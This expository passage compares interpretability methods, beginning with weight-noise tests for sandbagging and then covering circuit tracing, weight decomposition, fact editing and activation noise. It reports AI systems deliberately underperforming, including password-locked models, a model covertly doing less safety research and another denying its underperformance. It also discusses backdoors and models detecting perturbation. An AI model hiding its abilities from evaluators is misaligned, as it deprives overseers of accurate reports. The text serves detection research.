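The method was expensive, however. With Tice's settings, an evaluator runs a test on 500 perturbed copies of the model instead of running it once. Tice and colleagues put the computing bill for all their experiments at about $2,600, but they mostly used small models and short questions. The cost grows quickly when a large model needs dozens of steps for a single attempt at a task. In a commentary on the study, Taylor and Bloom call the method "surprisingly computationally intensive" and unreliable.

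The study has limits. Both models came from the same Llama model, and the researchers already knew which tasks the models underperformed on when they ran the noise test. They still could not get a clear signal, which makes the negative result more convincing. They also caution that a password-locked model may not represent itself as holding anything back. A model that reasons its way to underperforming, as Mistral Large did, could respond differently.

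The explanation for why trained underperformance should resist noise better than prompted underperformance is still a guess. A prompted model does badly because it follows one instruction in its context, and noise that weakens the effect of that instruction is enough to restore its default behaviour. In a password-locked model, doing badly is the default. But the two password-locked models in Tice's study had ratios of 3.12 and 5.00, so training alone doesn't determine whether underperformance resists noise. Those models had about seven billion weights, and different people had trained them on different tests.

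### When noise helps an honest model

Tice and colleagues assume that noise "should never substantially improve performance" in a model that is not concealing ability. Gan and Isola seem to have found that it sometimes does in large models.

The two results are closer than they look. Gan and Isola counted how many copies improved, while Tice and colleagues measured how much the best one improved. The best single copies in Zhang and colleagues' study raised the average score by only 1.6 points, a ratio of 1.04, which is well within the range Tice and colleagues measured for ordinary models.

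The premise fails on particular tasks. On the number puzzle Countdown, Cendra and colleagues found one expert-like copy of Qwen, which had a ratio of 2.2 on new questions, so lucky selection can't explain it. Tice's method treats ratios like that as a sign of sandbagging, but nobody has suggested that Qwen is hiding its ability on this task.

Gan and Isola rejected sandbagging as an explanation for their gains, for three reasons. First, noise substantially improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and code are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform. Second, the gains also appeared in models with only half a billion weights, and researchers generally regard sandbagging as a property of larger models. (The appendix gives the small model's GSM8K score after random guessing as 61.2 per cent, but the results table gives 54.1 and lists the higher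 figure under a different method.) Third, if a model knew the right answers and only sometimes withheld them, a vote over many answers from the unperturbed model should recover them, but their method beat such a vote on most tests.

The evidence from OLMo is good. The argument from voting is weak, since voting would also miss an answer that the model consistently withheld. It also depends on how one runs the vote, since voting alone did about as well as weight noise in Dufour and colleagues' version. If voting recovers the ability, Gan and Isola's argument no longer counts against concealment. A more mundane explanation also fits all of these results.

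### Low scores with innocent causes

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by finding the right prompt or answer format. Poor elicitation and concealment both lower a model's score, and the noise test can't distinguish between them.

A model that can solve 80 per cent of the problems on a test but puts its answer in the required format only three quarters of the time scores 60 per cent. A perturbed copy that happens to use the right format every time scores 80 per cent, a ratio of 1.33. A model with the same skill that deliberately spoils a quarter of its correct answers also scores 60 per cent, and a copy in which noise has broken this habit also scores 80 per cent, so the two cases cannot be told apart by their scores.

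The first case is common, and it accounted for much of Gan and Isola's gain under a strict checker. A base model such as OLMo's has not been trained to answer questions, so almost any test fails to bring out its full ability. Taylor and Bloom go further, saying that their own password-locked models do not differ in structure from poorly elicited models. Both kinds of model perform better after some change to the prompt.

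The cause of a low score hardly matters for some purposes, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If the score rises when noise is added to the weights, and stays up on new questions, the first measurement underestimated what the model can do. The cause matters when an evaluator has to decide whether the developer cheated or the model's training went wrong.

An evaluator can learn much less from a flat response. Cedar and Oak had average ratios close to 1 on tasks where they underperformed, so a model that passes the noise test may still be concealing ability.

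To find out why noise raised a score, an evaluator can rescore the answers with a lenient checker, which would expose a formatting problem, and read them to see whether the noised copies had resumed their reasoning or merely stopped favouring one letter. The most informative comparison uses two versions of a task that differ only in the reason to underperform, like the two developer's notes for Mistral Large. If noise raises the score in both versions, the model probably needed better elicitation, but if it raises the score only in the version with a reason to do badly, concealment is more likely.

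### A case that arose by itself

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did less work on safety research than on other research and did not tell the user. OpenAI's researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the other, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026).

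Unlike in the laboratory cases, nobody set out to produce this. It may not be sandbagging in the sense of a plan to look weak. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, thinks the model probably regards the tasks as dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The gap grew by half when the model was instructed to be careful. It shrank from 6 points to 0.75 when the researchers left out every attempt in which the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from the same week, OpenAI found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was hiding its ability in order to influence decisions about its release.

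Neither account mentions a test with weight noise. There seems to be no published weight-noise test on any naturally arising case, apart from the one on Mistral Large, which involved a staged developer's note. One obstacle is that outside researchers can't perturb weights that OpenAI doesn't release. This also applies to its o3 model, which, according to Cywiński and colleagues, underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

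OpenAI did change Astra's weights in another way, by subtracting from the finished model the weight change that one fine-tuning dataset produces, as with a task vector. Its researchers suspected this dataset because training on it had made a model more likely to invent restrictions and stop work on safety grounds. After the subtraction, Astra did more of the safety work and the gap disappeared. The researchers still couldn't say that the dataset was the cause, because other experiments didn't show that it could produce the behaviour alone.

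Random noise would be much less targeted here. It hardly moves the weights along any one direction chosen in advance, so it would barely reverse a specific piece of training. It could close the gap only by disrupting whatever makes the model do less, without damaging the model's ability to carry out long coding tasks. The matched tasks would at least make the result easier to interpret. A copy that improved equally under both descriptions would be a better coder, while one that improved only on the safety version would point to the behaviour that OpenAI was looking for.

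## Compared with circuit tracing, weight decomposition and model editing

Adding random noise to the weights can show that a model's score understates its ability, but not which part of the model lowered the score. Other methods identify specific parts, and they are easiest to compare on a single behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

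Circuit tracing produces a diagram of the steps that lead from this prompt to "Sally". Weight decomposition splits the weight matrices into parts and picks out the few that the prediction depends on. Model editing changes some weights so that the model gives a different answer. A whole-network probe produces a response profile, such as how far adding noise to all the weights moves the logit for "Sally" compared with the logits for thousands of other tokens in other texts.

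### Tracing the path to "Sally"

The best-known current form of circuit tracing is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. It takes four steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the blocks of simpler units in the model. It does so with a very large set of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
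2. Run the model on one prompt. Hold its shares of attention fixed, and add a correction term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's. On this prompt, the rewritten computation then gives exactly the model's output.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes directly to each later feature and to the output. This is the feature's activation times the weight that connects the two, so an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5.
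4. Keep the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

What remains is often hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, which a person groups and labels.

The correction terms are one weakness. They make the sums come out exactly but are themselves unexplained, so a path that leads back to one ends there. Without them, the best transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model led to the same next token as the model on only half of the test prompts, all of which the model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Matching the output also doesn't guarantee that the model works as the graph shows, so Ameisen and colleagues disturbed individual features in the real model and checked whether later features changed as the graph predicted. They generally did, with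 some deviations.

Holding attention fixed is a bigger problem for the Aunt Sally prompt. The graph has a strong connection from the earlier word "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model said "Sally" because it attended to that word. But a reader wants to know why the heads attended to that word and not another, and the graph doesn't show this.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head computes a relevance score from two lists, a query made from the current token and a key made from the token it may attend to. If the current token's activations are a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the other token's are a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then

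score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀMgⱼ)

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can sort the terms by size. (The full sum also has terms for errors and constants.)

In the heads that copy "Sally" to the end of the prompt, the largest terms gave a high score to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a selected group of heads. The model then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

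They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all the heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head makes up for it. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes. Perturbing all the weights also disturbs these backup heads.

The method still doesn't automatically explain competition between positions. A head may attend to one word mainly because its scores for the others are low, and finding out why requires manual inspection. Correction terms also leave some explanations incomplete. When Haiku picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, its heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but correction terms hid part of how that feature arose. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own units instead of transcoder features, but it also leaves out how features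 influence attention.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. A more ambitious aim is to read the connections between features directly from the weights, so that the description applies to every prompt. The main obstacle is that many of these connections are by-products of fitting the features into limited space.

Suppose a network has to store three features in a list of two numbers. The best it can do is point them in directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so whatever reads the first feature also picks up −0.5 times the second and the third. The three features would then appear to suppress one another in the weights, although the task doesn't require this. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two copies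 of a toy network from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They say they designed attribution graphs largely to avoid the problem of interference weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) then found interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million weights. When the model reaches the letters "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", it should predict "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

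To find out which connections matter, they calculated

effectiveness = ½ × average of aᵀBa

where a lists what the connection adds to each logit. B is, as before, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. The effectiveness of the "utions" connection was about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective connections from "IN". Other paths push "utions" so far down that its large weight hardly changes the probabilities.

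The small model can be written out as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01. But about half of the connections in a random sample lowered the loss on average, so even the useful ones would be far too many to read.

A whole-network probe is less prone to this error because it records outputs, and a connection that never affects the output adds nothing to the response. But it can't separate interference weights that do affect the output from useful weights, because both contribute to the response in the same way.

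### Splitting the weights into parts

Weight decomposition is the closest relative of global weight perturbation, since it also changes many weights together and compares the outputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the current approach in January 2025, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat a network's weights as one long list θ and look for parts that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

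Ideally, each part is one mechanism. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the output when the text is about France. Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and only a few needed to reproduce the output on any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, with small errors.

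*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied a successor of this method to phrase repetition. The network has two layers with one head each. Its input is a random sequence in which a marker token appears twice, and it must predict the token that followed the first marker. To do this, the token after the first marker must receive the information that it follows the marker, and the second marker must then attend to it. The decomposition found this circuit. Five of the six weight matrices needed one part each. The sixth needed 11, probably because it carries the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128. The result is clear, but the network had learned nothing else that could have interfered with the decomposition.

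In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire decomposed a general language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads one pattern v from the matrix's input and writes one pattern u to its output. A second network assigns every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then repeats these steps:

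1. Multiply each part by a random factor between g and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, and a part with importance 0 can keep any share of its strength, including none.
2. Search, by following the gradient, for the factors within these limits that change the model's output most.
3. Adjust the parts and the importance network so that the output probabilities stay close to the original model's in both cases.
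4. Penalise high importances, so that each token needs few parts and each part serves few tokens.

The search in step 2 catches parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would count both as unnecessary. The search would find that removing only one shifts the logit by 2. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the work, says that this search seemed important for identifying which parts are needed for a prediction, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

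VPD could use up to 38,912 parts across 24 matrices but used only about 10,000. On average, a token needed 205 of them. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes two paths formed by the parts used to predict "her" in the sentence "the princess lost her crown". One seems to carry information about femaleness from "princess" through the attention heads, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns such as "her".

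The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the parts were multiplied by random factors and to 2.94 when only the needed parts were kept, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training computation. Searching for damaging factors did much more harm. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The "unnecessary" parts are therefore unnecessary under random removal and a short search, but a longer search finds combinations that wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between random and worst-case changes in large models.

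Step 1 is also a global weight perturbation, but its factors differ from token to token. The importances determine in advance which changes should leave the output the same, so if the output differs under those changes, the decomposition is wrong. Adding plain noise involves no such prediction, so its results are harder to disprove.

It is uncertain whether VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) asked a language model to spot the odd one out among five pieces of text, four of which activated the same part. For one matrix in each of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, VPD's parts scored 20 and 22 per cent, where guessing would score 20. Their own method, which ties each part to a feature in the activations, scored 62 and 57. They were testing a competing method under their own settings, but VPD also stayed near chance in a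 setup more favourable to it.

They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. In one of its induction heads, they found a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to the token after a name. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's usual attention pattern, which is direct evidence that these weights matter for copying. But the key part responds to the token after any name, so the decomposition doesn't fully explain how the head picks the token after the right name.

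### Editing a fact, and what location has to do with it

Model editing became a research topic of its own largely through work on facts. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues changed single facts in GPT models, the kind of edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated a matrix W in one block of simpler units as a lookup table. Let k be the activations that reach it after the model has read "Eiffel Tower", and let v be the output that would lead to "Rome". The edit is

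ΔW = (v − Wk)rᵀ / (r·k)

Multiplying ΔW by k gives v − Wk, so the new matrix W + ΔW maps k to v. This holds for almost any r, and Meng and colleagues chose an r that disturbs the outputs for other typical inputs as little as possible. The change has rank one, like the behaviour edits of Perin and colleagues.

They used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. They ran the prompt with noise on the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time and noted which restorations brought the answer back. This pointed to layers near the middle of the network.

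In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where editing works. An edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Information about the Eiffel Tower passes through many layers before the model answers, and an edit that raises the logit for "Rome" enough can work at any of them. If "Paris" leads by 4 logits, adding 5 to "Rome" reverses the answer whichever layer the increase comes from. A successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

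Decomposition has since given researchers another way to choose where to edit. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Of the 96 active parts, three in the first layer responded only to the athletes' names. Suppressing those for one athlete made the right sport much less probable and had little effect on the other athlete. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the suppression had removed the link in only one direction. Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts start in the first layer rather than the middle layers. Two sentences are a very small basis for this, although they also tested the suppression on 100 synthetic facts.

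Goodfire's researchers found a part that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". Knowing what the part does was enough to predict how to edit it. They changed what it writes so that the model completed every emoticon with an "o", giving a shocked face. The edit had about as few unwanted effects as fine-tuning but didn't work quite as well.

Cao and colleagues picked a feature in the output of a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, removed the parts most closely linked to it, and measured how much that feature changed relative to all the others. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed the same number of random parts. With VPD's parts, it was 0.9 times as high. But even in the better case, the ratio itself was only 0.053, so the effects of most edits were far from limited to the chosen feature.

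Fact editing is of little use in the Aunt Sally case because the model reads her name from the prompt rather than storing it. A researcher could disable the weights that copy names, as Cao and colleagues did, but this would also affect how the model handles many other texts with repeated names.

### Disturbing the activations instead

A researcher who suspects that Haiku reads the answer from the word "Sally" can also disturb the activations only at that word. No fixed change to the weights can do this, because the same weights process every word.

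Ren, Luo and Li (2026) make a broader case for activation noise in *APEX*. They add random noise to every activation of a trained image classifier, run it many times on the same picture, and count how often it predicts each class. They argue that noise in the picture can produce only some of the possible patterns of activations. They object to weight noise because it changes the network under study, so the response mixes the original network's behavior with the effects of the noise.

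They tested this on classifiers that had learned two interchangeable labels. To create these labels, they removed all the pictures of one class and gave its label to a random half of the pictures of another. As the activation noise grew, predictions moved steadily from one label to the other. Neither noise in the pictures nor noise in the weights produced this shift.

The result doesn't rule out that weight noise can reach the relevant activations. As Dufour and colleagues describe, noise in a matrix shifts its output by the noise matrix times the input x. For one input, this shift is random noise on every output value, with standard deviation σ times the length of x, and it can point in any direction. Across several inputs, the same weight noise shifts the outputs for similar inputs in similar ways, while fresh activation noise shifts each one independently. Also, the units in many image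 classifiers never output negative numbers. Ren and colleagues add their activation noise to the units' outputs, so some of the resulting activations are impossible for the network to produce by itself. The size of the noise may matter too, since they set the weight noise at a tenth of the scale of the activation noise.

With very strong activation noise, the pattern of predictions depends only on the network, not on the input image. This exposed backdoors, hidden triggers that make a classifier answer with one chosen class. Backdoored networks predicted that class nearly every time, while ordinary networks spread their predictions over many classes. The pattern held for five kinds of backdoor attack but was weaker in vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models.

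Another drawback of activation noise in safety tests is that a model hiding an ability might notice the test. Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed a model's activations on one sentence of a text and asked the model which sentence it was. All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Weight noise affects the whole text, so the model has no undisturbed sentence for comparison, but nobody seems to have tested whether models can detect weight noise.

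Weight noise is also easier to apply consistently across models. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares language models' errors with those of people who have lost language abilities. It adds multiplicative noise to the weights of selected units, partly because this method works the same way in any transformer and the damage can be increased smoothly from slight to severe.

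### Which method to use first

The table compares the methods as researchers usually apply them.

| | Circuit tracing | Weight decomposition | Fact editing | Activation noise | Global weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior hypothesis | An output to explain | None | A fact and its replacement | None, or a place to disturb | None |
| Inputs | One prompt, after training on much text | Much text | Prompts about the fact | Test inputs | Test inputs |
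| What it localises | Features and paths | Parts of weight matrices | A place where a change works | A layer or word, if noise is confined to it | Usually nothing |
| Causal strength | Moderate until interventions confirm it | High for parts that pass removal tests | High for the new answer, low for storage | High for the response, low for its cause | High for the response, low for its cause |
| Cost | High at first, then low per prompt | High | Low | Low | Low for noise, high for susceptibilities |
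| Typical false reading | The transcoder's path is the model's path | An unneeded part never matters | The fact was stored where the edit worked | Impossible activations reveal what the network learned | General fragility is a learned structure |

A whole-network probe should come first when nobody knows which behaviour to look at. A graph for the Aunt Sally prompt doesn't show what else the model does, whereas Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to identify the induction heads without any information about copying. A probe is also well suited to comparing many saved copies of a model, since training a new transcoder for each would take a lot of compute, and to studying models too large to decompose reliably.

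Perturbing all of a model's weights can't explain an individual answer. Suppose one model copies "Sally" because it is the only name in the text, and another copies it because it is the name of an aunt. Weight noise might damage both predictions equally. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would trace the attention scores or change the prompt, for example by adding a neighbour called Tom.

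Perturbing all the weights doesn't identify which ones to change. The network's response to noise is the combined effect of millions of small changes, most of them irrelevant to any one fact. An engineer needs specific candidate weights before editing, and then has to test the edited model on other facts and tasks.

The methods are most useful when the results of one can contradict those of another. If a probe shows that predictions of repeated names are unusually sensitive to noise, tracing a few such prompts should lead to a small group of heads, and removing the matching weights should stop the model from copying names. If the model still copies names just as well, either backup heads have taken over or the traced path was never the important one. Repeating the removal with the other heads' attention held fixed would distinguish these explanations.
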